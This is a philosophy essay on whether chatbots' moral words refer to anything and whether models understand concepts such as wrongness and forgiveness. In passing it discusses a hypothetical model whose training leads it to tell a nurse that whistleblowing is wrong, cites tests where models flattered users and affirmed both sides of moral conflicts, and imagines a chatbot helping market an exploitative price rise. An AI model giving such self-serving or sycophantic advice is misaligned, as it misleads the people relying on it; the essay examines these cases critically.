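### Using a word one only partly understands

Tyler Burge, another American philosopher, extended Putnam's point from words to thoughts in 1979. His example is a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. When his thigh begins to hurt, he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be causing the pain.

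Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences, in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for pains like the one in his thigh. There he uses the word correctly when he says he has arthritis in his thigh. But he is not expressing a belief about arthritis, because the word in that community covers a wider class of complaints. Since the man is the same in both cases, Burge concludes that the difference in his beliefs comes from the community.

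The example shows that Greenberg's distinction between possessing a concept and mastering it can be taken literally. If the patient lacked the concept of arthritis, he could not have had a false belief about arthritis, and the doctor would have had nothing to correct. He has the concept but uses the word deferentially, relying on other speakers to fix its meaning. Similarly, a boy might think that forgiving is the same as forgetting, and say that he has forgiven his sister because he no longer remembers what they fought about. If he would accept correction from his parents, it is natural to say that he has a false belief about forgiveness, not a true one about forgetting.

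### Words that come with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two ways of producing the same sentence. At a picnic, some ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A student called Luke sends a friend the same words, which he has just read in a very short article. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, not Peano. The ants have said nothing about anybody, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Peano, even though the one thing he believes about Peano is true only of Gödel.

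Mandelkern and Linzen think that Luke differs from the ants because his word has the right history. He took the name from people who had taken it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. If a model learns the name from the same article, its word has that history too. Mandelkern and Linzen can therefore answer Bender and Koller's octopus argument by saying that a model's training text is more than form, because people have already used the words in it to refer to things.

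Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy gradually learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber. The example shows that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it. But Izzy is human, and we may accept his words so readily because we assume that he is thinking. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they leave that question open.

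Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further and argue that existing theories of meaning are too centred on human beings. They propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, whether or not it intends to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for the name. Either the vector has no dominant source or the source is a famous boxer, in which case a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. The objection is less damaging than it looks because a model then adjusts each word's vector to reflect the surrounding words. But Cappelen and Dever would still need to explain how the surrounding words select the right source.

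Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that models are like libraries. A page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, and so does a photocopy of it, even if the page blew into a faulty copier. The copy has derivative meaning, which depends on the meaning of the original. This account is harder to apply to models because they mostly produce new sentences. A program that copied single words at random from a library might occasionally produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564" by chance, but Lederman and Mahowald do not count the result as a meaningful sentence. A language model is different because the intelligibility of its output depends on that of its training text. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model's new sentences can have derivative meaning as whole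 sentences, as well as word by word.

If they are right, Copilot's reply to the user who lost $130 was meaningful English, even if nobody had written exactly those sentences before and Copilot intended nothing by them. Their view directly contradicts the claim that words without an intention behind them are only shapes.

Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that the library comparison does not easily explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent a new name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably no one had ever called him that, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to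 stand for Robespierre, as a librarian might. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well, and on that view the case is evidence that GPT-4 had such an intention. A sceptic could reply that "Marion Starlight" is just shorthand for the description around it, whose words inherited their meaning in the usual way.

### Whether a model's internal states are about anything

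The words a model produces have inherited meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the model's internal states are also about things in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They take two conditions for this from theories of mental representation. The state must carry information about the thing, and the system must have acquired the state through a process, such as evolution or learning, that gave it the function of carrying that information. Without that function, misrepresenting something would be no different from not representing it.

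Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and their thoughts are about it because of what others have told them. Models are connected to it through other people's words too. The second condition is harder to meet, because next-word predictions are judged against more text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to training on feedback, as Butlin and Viebahn do, but apply the idea to a model's internal states instead of its sentences. If raters reward true answers, the states that help produce those answers acquire the function of tracking how the world is.

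Other philosophers are unconvinced. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem is still unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that the history of the training text can explain how a model's words connect with earlier human uses, but finds this explanation incomplete.

### Whether deferring takes an intention

The patient with arthritis defers to his doctor, and it is natural to think that he must in some sense intend to. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model that cannot intend to defer cannot borrow meanings from other speakers, so its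 words have none.

Kripke's example does not quite support that conclusion. The owner of the aardvark decides to use the name in a new way, and that decision breaks the link with the emperor. This does not show that the link also breaks when a speaker makes no decision. The faulty photocopier does not intend to follow anyone's usage, but its page is still about Shakespeare.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since small children use names successfully without being able to say anything about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have something similar. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a speaker may be unable to put the intention into words, but they deny that a model has even that. They think a model stores only which pieces of text tend to occur together, not what any of them stands for. This conclusion is too quick,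 since Coelho Mollo and Millière cite research that recovered information about the locations of cities from models' internal representations. But they also warn that a match between a model's internal structure and the world's is not enough for reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument from ambiguity. If Sita says "a bat is stuck in the window", she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and her intention determines which. Copilot's "sorry" could likewise mean sympathy or an admission of fault. English speakers use the word for both, so its history cannot determine which meaning it had in the reply. If a human adviser had written the reply, we could have asked what she meant, but if Copilot had no intentions, the question may have no answer.

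But a sentence with two possible meanings still has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reach their wider conclusion by adding that any string of letters could have meant something else in another possible language, and that speakers' intentions determine which language is in use. It seems simpler to say that Copilot's reply was in English because its training text was. Copilot's words therefore still have a public meaning despite the ambiguity argument, but that meaning is sometimes too indefinite for us to tell whether Copilot admitted anything.

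Deference also shows in how a speaker responds to correction. Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction, but he presumably would not accept one from a stranger who said that arthritis was a kind of rash. If a chatbot explained forgiveness well and then agreed with any user who told it that forgiving was just forgetting, it would be deferring to the latest speaker instead of the community. Its words would still have the same history, but the comparison with Burge's patient would be weaker.

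### What "wrong" refers to

Most of this literature is about names, substances and trees, and much less of it concerns moral words. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, and Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, describes its discussion of AI as relatively underdeveloped. Lu suspects this is because the ethics of current systems is really the ethics of their designers, and so raises few new questions about the nature of morality. But even if a chatbot's moral views come entirely from people, we can still ask what its word "wrong" refers to.

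We can point to beeches and find experts who recognise them, but we cannot point to wrongness in the same way, and people disagree about who the moral experts are, or whether there are any. The American philosopher Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that moral words nevertheless work much like "water". People used "water" to refer to H2O long before they knew what water was made of, because H2O was the stuff that caused them to use the word as they did. Boyd thought that some natural property of actions or people similarly regulates our use of each moral word, and that the word refers to that property. For example, *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, supposes that our practices of praise in fact respond to whether acts maximise happiness. "Right" would then refer to maximising happiness, even if many competent speakers denied it.

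This theory would make it fairly easy for a model to talk about wrongness. Whatever property regulates human uses of "wrong" has influenced the text people have written, and the model's use of the word depends on that text. Even if a model had a confused moral theory, its false statements could still be about wrongness, just as people with a confused chemistry once made false statements about water.

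In the early 1990s Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons answered Boyd with an argument based on another of Putnam's examples. Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. If one of them said "water is not H2O", she would not be contradicting us. On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, the people are much like us and use "right" and "wrong" to decide what to do and whom to blame, but a different property regulates their use of these words. For example, an act's consequences might regulate our use, and whether the act follows certain rules might regulate theirs.

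Suppose someone from Earth and someone from Moral Twin Earth discuss whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. One says it is wrong and the other says it is not. Most people who hear the story think the two disagree about the same question. If Boyd is right, however, they are talking about different properties, and neither contradicts the other. Horgan and Timmons conclude that a causal theory may work for "water" but does not work for "wrong".

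Boyd's defenders have several answers. Jorn Sonderholm tried to explain away the intuition that the two speakers disagree, and Horgan and Timmons defend that intuition against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Geirsson, in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, accepts that the speakers disagree but denies that this requires their words to have the same referent. Pekka Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (2018) that critics have left out the epistemic constraint that Boyd's theory places on reference. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and its influence tends, over time, to make what they say with the word more nearly true of it.

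### A chatbot from Moral Twin Earth

Developers could accidentally produce something like an inhabitant of Moral Twin Earth. Suppose a company trains a model on ordinary human writing and then on the judgements of raters, who mark down any answer that might embarrass the company. After training, the risk of embarrassment largely determines when the model calls something wrong. A nurse asks whether she may tell a newspaper about dangerous conditions at her hospital. The model replies that it would be wrong, and she says it would not.

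The model's "wrong" probably still has the meaning it has in the nurse's community, which would make the model's answer false. She asked what she ought to do, and she has good reason to treat the answer as bad moral advice. If the model's own use of "wrong" fixed what the word refers to, a simple causal theory would imply that the answer was a true claim about embarrassment and that her reply did not contradict it, which is hard to believe. The case therefore supports both the public-meaning view and Horgan and Timmons's argument against a simple causal theory. In their story, the twins' words seem to be moral words because of the part they play in decisions and blame. The model's word plays that part in the nurse's conduct, even if it plays none in the model's own.

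Under Boyd's further requirement, training on feedback would tie the model's "wrong" more closely to wrongness only if it made the model's moral statements more accurate. Raters can look up what a model says about uranium, but they mostly have to judge its moral statements against their own moral opinions, and they may prefer answers that please them. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites tests in which models tended to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm both sides of moral conflicts. If approval shapes a model's moral statements more than accuracy does, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from feedback works less well for "wrong" than for "uranium", and the link between "wrong" and wrongness would come mainly from the human text.

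The human text comes from many communities that disagree about morality. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make it partly indeterminate what its words refer to, although they think people face a milder form of the same problem. *Recognition Without Authorization* also cites research that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. That finding alone does not show that the models mean different things by "wrong", just as an argument about abortion does not show that two neighbours mean different things by it.

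A model's words may also mean something different from what its internal states represent. In a post following the 2026 publication of the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may represent features of the world that match no human concept. The state that leads a model to produce "wrong" might then track something we have no concept of, even though the word keeps its usual meaning.

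### "Forgive" and the practice behind it

"Forgive" depends on people in a different way from "wrong". Many philosophers think slavery was wrong even in societies where everybody accepted it. It is much harder to imagine that everybody has always been mistaken about what forgiving is. "Forgive" is more like "checkmate" or "resign", because it would refer to nothing if people had no practice of holding wrongs against one another and then stopping.

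This makes it easier for a model to refer to forgiveness, because the word need only refer to a practice that human writing describes at length, not to a hidden property that has regulated everyone's use of it. When a chatbot says that Nelson Mandela forgave his jailers, "forgave" means what it would mean in a newspaper. But the practice varies between communities. Some let a priest forgive sins in God's name, while others insist that only the person who suffered a wrong can forgive it. A model that has learned from both may use the word without any settled view of who is entitled to forgive.

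A chatbot's "I forgive you" can have its usual meaning even if the chatbot has not forgiven anyone, just as a lecturer can write "I apologise" on the board without apologising to anyone.

### Deferring on moral matters

In many areas it is sensible to take an expert's word. Burge's patient would be foolish to keep insisting that he had arthritis in his thigh. Some philosophers think morality is different. In 2009 Alison Hills described Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat and realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many people feel that something is missing here, though they would see nothing odd in her taking the friend's word about a train time. Hills's explanation is that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why.

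Even if Hills is right, Eleanor's words keep their public meaning. She relies on her friend to find out which acts are wrong, whereas Putnam relied on botanists to fix what "beech" refers to. Eleanor may have understood the word "wrong" perfectly well before she asked. So a chatbot that takes all its moral opinions from other people could be a poor moral thinker whose moral words still mean what ours do.

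A better reason to think that deference works differently for "wrong" is that agreement among the recognised experts cannot settle what the word applies to, though it arguably can for "arthritis". If every doctor agrees that "arthritis" applies only to joints, a patient who insists otherwise is misusing the word. But an abolitionist who called slavery wrong in a society where every judge and priest approved of it was using the word correctly to say that the authorities were mistaken.

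Suppose developers trained a model only on the writings of a slave-owning society, and it produced the sentence "Slavery is not wrong." If "wrong" referred to whatever that society's authorities condemned, the sentence would be true. If the word's history connects it with wrongness itself, the sentence repeats a terrible mistake. The second description is more convincing, and a defender of the public-meaning view can accept it. But she then has to explain what connects the word with wrongness when nearly everyone who uses it is mistaken, and Boyd and his critics have been unable to settle that question.

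### Meaning without understanding

Public meaning shows little about the speaker, since even the bank's recorded apology has it. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss whether a model's words refer, and leave aside the separate question of whether the model itself refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a bolder claim about models' internal states, but they too say that it does not imply that a model understands language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it lets a chatbot's moral statements be true or false, so the nurse can reasonably object to the advice she received.

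Burge's example, like Greenberg's, concerns somebody who plainly has thoughts. It therefore cannot show whether a language model has any, even though Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis and not just the word.

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, go further. They propose a theory of meaning that applies to more than human beings, and suggest that a model grasps morality in concept before developers try to align it with particular values. That conclusion needs more than the history of the model's words, because the words in a photocopied sermon on repentance have the right history too. Unlike a photocopier, which can only reproduce the page, a chatbot can answer a question about the sermon, apply its lesson to a case the preacher never mentioned, and say whether a thief who regrets only being caught has repented.

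## The view that understanding a moral concept is being able to use it well

Some philosophers think that understanding a concept means having practical abilities, such as being able to apply a sermon on repentance to a new case. On their view, a speaker understands "forgive" if she knows when the word applies and what saying it implies and rules out. If they are right, we could find out whether a chatbot understands forgiveness by testing how well it uses the word.

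### Brandom's parrot

Suppose a trainer teaches a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot becomes as reliable as any human observer. The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues that the human still differs from the parrot in treating "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", and as implying "That's coloured". He takes the idea from an earlier American philosopher, Wilfrid Sellars, who held that a response expresses a concept only if it plays a part in making claims and giving reasons for them. On this view, grasping a concept is a practical skill. A speaker has to tell good inferences from bad ones but need not be able to state the rules.

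This view, known as inferentialism, explains a word's meaning by its role in inference: what entitles a speaker to a claim, what the claim commits her to, and what it rules out. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) gives two of Brandom's examples. Anyone who claims that a figure is rectangular is committed to its having several sides. A sailor who sees a red sky in the morning is entitled to predict a storm, but may lose that entitlement if the barometer is rising. Most moral inferences can be overturned in the same way. "He promised to pay" is a good reason to conclude that he ought to pay, unless somebody forced him to promise.

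Unlike Brandom's parrot, which can see red things but infer nothing from their being red, a chatbot trained only on text can make the inferences but has never seen a colour. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that this matters to Brandom's version of the theory, which can count the step from seeing something to describing it as part of a word's role. A text-only model may fit only a more extreme version that leaves perception out, though models that also process images might fit Brandom's.

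With "wrong", the step from words to action probably matters more than the step from perception to words. People call it wrong when they see a man kicking a dog, but they also decide that something would be wrong and then don't do it. A chatbot could make every inference between sentences correctly and still lack this connection between judging something wrong and not doing it.

### Meaning as a place among other concepts

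Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a similar view from cognitive science. They are answering Bender and Koller's octopus argument, which assumes that words get their meaning from things outside language. Their best example is a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house, or scented stamps that intelligent ants use. Nobody thinks of all these when learning the word, but we recognise each as a stamp because people would pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its conceptual role, which is their term for its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

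Forgiveness fits this account at least as well as stamps do. People can forgive with a letter, a nod or an invitation to Sunday lunch. These acts have nothing visible in common, but they count as forgiveness because of their connection with a wrong, a victim and the resentment she gives up.

Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn such connections from text because human concepts helped to produce the text. They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it was trained without zinc ions, it often places the parts of a protein correctly around the spot where one belongs. A model might similarly learn from thousands of quarrels that resentment requires somebody to blame, even if no sentence in its training text says so.

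Brandom's account is about the inferences speakers ought to make, while Piantadosi and Hill's is about how a system's internal states actually affect one another. If a chatbot regularly infers "She has to forgive him" from "He apologised", Brandom can say that it has made a mistake about forgiveness. Piantadosi and Hill need some way to tell whether it has made a mistaken link or has a different concept with the same name. They could reply that concepts can improve without being replaced, as people's concept of water did when they discovered its chemical composition. But they would also need to say how many wrong links a concept can contain and still be a concept of forgiveness.

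They do not claim that models have captured human concepts perfectly. They say models lack, among other things, knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. That gap is probably more serious for "sorry" than for "stamp". Researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

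### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills, who described Eleanor and her reliable friend, has a more specific account of what it takes to understand why an act is wrong. She developed it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, sets out six abilities. Suppose that a boy reads his sister's diary, and that this is wrong because she wrote it for herself alone. Someone who understands why it is wrong can, at least to some extent:

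1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain why in her own words;
3. conclude that the boy did wrong when she learns that the diary was private;
4. reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a man who reads his wife's letters to her doctor;
5. give the right reason when she learns only that reading the diary was wrong;
6. give the right reason when she learns only that reading the letters was wrong.

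She must also believe that the act is wrong, and for the right reason. If her friend is right, Eleanor knows that eating meat is wrong, but she may have none of these abilities.

The fourth and sixth are the hardest to fake because they require judgements about a different case. A student could memorise a good explanation of why it is wrong to read someone's diary and still not know what to say about letters. Chatbots are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a case that does not appear in it in some form, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding from a chatbot than from a student.

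Hills also argues that someone can have understanding without knowledge. Suppose a student reads in a very inaccurate textbook that Pol Pot was responsible for millions of deaths. The textbook happens to be right about this, but it is too unreliable to give her knowledge. Hills thinks the student can still understand why Pol Pot was evil. If so, the mixed quality of a chatbot's training text does not by itself prevent the chatbot from understanding.

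### One injury and five verdicts

Words for responses to injury are a good test of these abilities, because they are close in meaning and people use them loosely. Suppose Lena shoves Omar on a railway platform, and he falls and breaks his wrist.

Lena has an excuse for shoving Omar if a pharmacist gave her the wrong tablets and, while delirious from them, she took him for an attacker. She has a justification if she shoved him out of the way of a heavy luggage trolley. If she shoved him in a temper, Omar might condone it. He plays in her band and doesn't want to lose his place, so he says nothing and carries on as before, still resenting her. Or he might go to the police, a court might convict her of assault, and the president might pardon her. Or she might apologise, and Omar might forgive her.

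| Verdict | What it presupposes | What it permits | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | The shove was wrong, but Lena's condition means that she is not to blame | A bystander could rightly have held her back | Blaming or punishing her for it |
| Justification | The reasons for the shove outweighed the reasons against it | Anyone else in her position could have done the same | Blame, and forgiveness of the shove |
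| Condonation | Omar knows of the shove and has some objection to it | He can go on resenting her | Making an issue of it while still condoning it |
| Legal pardon | An offence in law, and an official with the power to pardon it | Omar can go on resenting her, and can usually still sue | Further punishment for that offence |
| Forgiveness | The shove was wrong, Lena was to blame, and Omar was the victim | He can keep his distance and, on many accounts, still ask her to pay his medical bills | Continuing to hold the shove against her |

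A speaker who knew only the vocabulary would probably do well at first, because he would know that apologies follow injuries and forgiveness follows apologies. But he might then have Lena apologise for saving Omar from the trolley, and have Omar forgive her. He might also take "She had an excuse" to mean "She did nothing wrong", and conclude that a bystander should have let the delirious Lena go ahead.

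Condonation would be especially easy to mistake for forgiveness, since in both cases Omar stays in the band and says no more about the shove. The two differ in other ways, such as whether he still resents her. The rest of the band can also condone the shove by ignoring it, but on the usual view they cannot forgive it on his behalf.

A speaker misled by the phrase "I beg your pardon" might think that the president had forgiven Lena on Omar's behalf. He might also infer from the pardon that she was innocent. That inference is usually wrong, but governments sometimes pardon people because they have come to believe them innocent, so even a well-informed speaker has to ask why the president pardoned her.

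Some of the verdicts can be combined. Omar can forgive Lena even if the president refuses to pardon her, and vice versa. But Omar cannot coherently forgive her for the shove while maintaining that she was fully justified. An extra fact can also complicate a verdict without reversing it. If the trolley was rolling because Lena had carelessly let go of it, she was still right to shove Omar clear, but she owes him an apology for letting go of it. Adding that Omar was wearing a green coat changes nothing. Someone who understands these concepts can tell which additions matter, and experiments are needed to find out whether chatbots can too.

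### A functional equivalent of practical judgement

*Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) discusses this sensitivity to added facts. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that they could will everyone to follow. Critics such as Jonathan Dancy object that Kant's test does not specify which facts belong in the maxim. In Dancy's example, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence. If the court convicted the person unjustly, however, causing the pain is still wrong.

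Some Kantians reply that people use practical judgement to pick out the relevant facts. Suppose someone has promised to give Toby $5,000. She starts from the principle that she ought to keep her promises. Using practical judgement, she notices that she made this promise under duress, and revises the principle to allow breaking such promises. She then asks whether everyone could follow the revised principle.

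Sanwoolu argues that AI systems cannot be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no free will and cannot set moral laws for themselves. But she thinks transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of practical judgement. Through a mechanism called self-attention, a transformer can use the surrounding words to distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". She compares this to the way human judgement brings a particular case under a general rule.

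In 2024, Sanwoolu asked Google Gemini about Harry, who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was that Harry's maxim was to use such an oven even though it wasted energy, and that his action was unethical. When she asked for other possible maxims, it gave three, one of which was that Harry couldn't afford a better oven. Sanwoolu admits that Gemini's answers mostly concerned what would happen if everybody behaved like Harry, whereas Kant asks whether a person could consistently will that everybody do so. She describes Gemini's sensitivity to context as a simulation rather than moral deliberation.

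The comparison with self-attention is the weakest part of her argument. Self-attention works the same way when a model gives terrible moral advice, so having it does not show that a model can find the morally relevant facts. Only the model's verdicts could show that, and one conversation about an oven is little evidence. Gemini also condemned Harry before considering whether he had any choice. If he was too poor to replace the oven, he had at least an excuse, and a person who understood excuses well would have considered this sooner.

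Her more modest claim, that a machine might follow a moral rule without being a moral agent, is easier to accept. A child may likewise tell the truth because her parents forbid lying, long before she understands why lying is wrong. Following the rule would make the machine safer to use, but it would not show that the machine understood the rule.

### Going the whole hog

Other philosophers make much larger claims for machines. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris".

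Cappelen and Dever then add several connecting claims. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore believes things about it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. A system that can choose actions to reach its goals, and answers to suit the questions, can reason. Cappelen and Dever treat these claims as reasonable steps from evidence and do not commit themselves to any theory of what belief or intention is. They leave consciousness out of the book.

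Cappelen and Dever are most persuasive when they answer dismissive objections. Critics often say that a language model is just a sophisticated autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player, and that a hundred-dollar bill is valuable even though it is made of dyed cotton and linen. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no thoughts.

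However, critics can use the connecting claims against the opening observation. If a system must have intentions to answer questions, then anyone who doubts that ChatGPT has intentions has a reason to doubt that it answers questions. They can say that we have only observed it producing correct sentences. Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point at length, and they are right that we credit other people with understanding without examining their brains. But we also know that other people are built like us and learned to speak much as we did, and neither is true of ChatGPT.

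Their argument would be harder to extend to remorse. They suggest in a footnote that emotions, virtues and vices could be added to the list of what models have, but they do not work out the details. Reliable answers are fairly strong evidence of knowledge, because it is hard to be right repeatedly about a subject without knowing anything about it. Apologies are much weaker evidence of remorse, since people often apologise without feeling any. A reader could therefore accept that ChatGPT knows the capital of France without accepting that a chatbot is sorry when it says it is.

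In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If they are right, more impressive answers are unlikely to settle them.

### Answering for what one says

Brandom himself might not count a chatbot as a speaker, however good its inferences are. On his account, people who talk to one another keep track of what each is committed and entitled to say, as players keep score in a game. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that this scorekeeping requires people who hold one another to account, and that language models only supply possible moves, while humans decide what standing those moves have.

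Suppose Omar asks a chatbot whether Lena is to blame, and it replies that the tablets excuse her completely. If a friend had said this, Omar could ask her why, and complain later if she had spoken without knowing the facts. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes how, when a speaker claims more than the evidence supports, readers build further conclusions on the claim and the speaker may never have to answer for them. Omar might drop a reasonable complaint because of the chatbot's answer, and the chatbot would lose nothing if the answer was careless.

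This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot commits itself to anything by what it says, but a weaker reason to doubt that it understands commitment. A tennis umpire can keep score without playing, and a chatbot might likewise work out what Lena's excuse commits her to without having any commitments of its own. A follower of Brandom could answer that umpires are accountable too, since they can lose their jobs for bad calls.

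But understanding does not seem to require accountability that lasts. A man with severe amnesia who forgets every conversation within an hour may still explain very well how forgiving differs from condoning, even though there is no point in reminding him the next day of what he said. During the conversation, he can defend his explanation and withdraw it if somebody gives him a good reason. If he withdrew it whenever anyone frowned, we would begin to doubt that he understood it. It seems fair to expect a chatbot, at least within a conversation, to defend its explanations and withdraw them only for good reasons.

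### Explaining a wrong and seeing what follows

Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine and raising its price enormously. The manager can explain that this would be wrong because he could not justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the medicine. But he sees no reason why that should stop him, and concludes that he should raise the price. He seems to have all six of Hills's abilities, but Dishaw thinks the manager's moral understanding is defective because he does not see how the wrongness of an act bears on what he should do.

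Dishaw compares the manager with an imagined second one, who concludes that he should not raise the price but gives in to greed. The second manager's only fault is in his motivation, whereas the original manager has also made a mistake in his thinking, because he never reaches that conclusion. Dishaw uses this contrast to answer the objection that the original manager is what philosophers call an amoralist, someone who understands perfectly well and just doesn't care.

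A defender of Hills could say instead that somebody who misses this point doesn't really know what wrongness is, and so cannot understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw thinks this demands too much. Alice can understand that Zoe became an ophthalmologist for the pay and the chance to help people, even if Alice doesn't know that ophthalmologists are doctors, because that fact plays no part in the explanation. In the same way, the manager's mistake about what follows from wrongness does not undermine his account of what makes the price rise wrong.

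If Dishaw is right, Hills's list is incomplete, but the general view that understanding is skilled use could still be right. The manager has missed the inference from "It would be wrong" to "I shouldn't do it", and for an inferentialist this inference is part of what "wrong" means. A chatbot could easily draw it for him and advise him not to raise the price. It is harder to say what would count as the chatbot drawing it in its own case. Suppose the manager ignores the advice and asks for a cheerful press release about the new price, and the chatbot writes one. It has explained the wrong and then helped to commit it. If the manager's human assistant did the same, we would want to know whether she had failed to see that the wrongness was a reason for her to refuse, or had seen it but was afraid of losing her job. Neither description obviously fits the chatbot.

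Dishaw's other main example is more favourable to machines. Anna, a journalist, has to decide whether to tell her parents that she is going to a dangerous place. She weighs the wrong of lying against the sleepless nights the truth would cause them, and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong decision, but he thinks Anna still partly understands her situation, because she has seen which facts matter and why. A chatbot that reached the wrong verdict on a hard case could deserve similar credit if it had weighed the right considerations.

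In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa raises a different objection to Hills. She argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that a list of abilities to explain and infer cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone whose friend has lied to her may come to understand a kind of wrong that she could already explain. A chatbot has never had a friend who could betray it, so it lacks this experience however many accounts of betrayal it reads.

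## The view that moral concepts cannot be understood without feeling or concern

People learn from a friend's betrayal partly through how much it hurts. Some philosophers think nobody can understand moral words without feelings like this, or at least without caring about what the words describe. If they are right, a chatbot could use the word "betrayal" correctly and still not understand what betrayal is.

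Versions of this demand are nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in June 1949, Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, said, "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." The introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a discussion in which Jefferson took part, recalls the remark.

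The mathematician Alan Turing answered Jefferson a year after the lecture. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jefferson would not have accepted the result. Turing quotes him as wanting a machine to write a sonnet or a concerto out of its own thoughts and feelings, "not by the chance fall of symbols", and as saying that no mechanism could be miserable about its mistakes.

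Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be certain that a machine feels anything is to be that machine. It would also leave each of us uncertain whether anyone else thinks, a conclusion people avoid by politely assuming that everybody does. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine discusses a sonnet it has written. When the examiner suggests comparing the beloved to a winter's day, the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss this machine as an easy contrivance.

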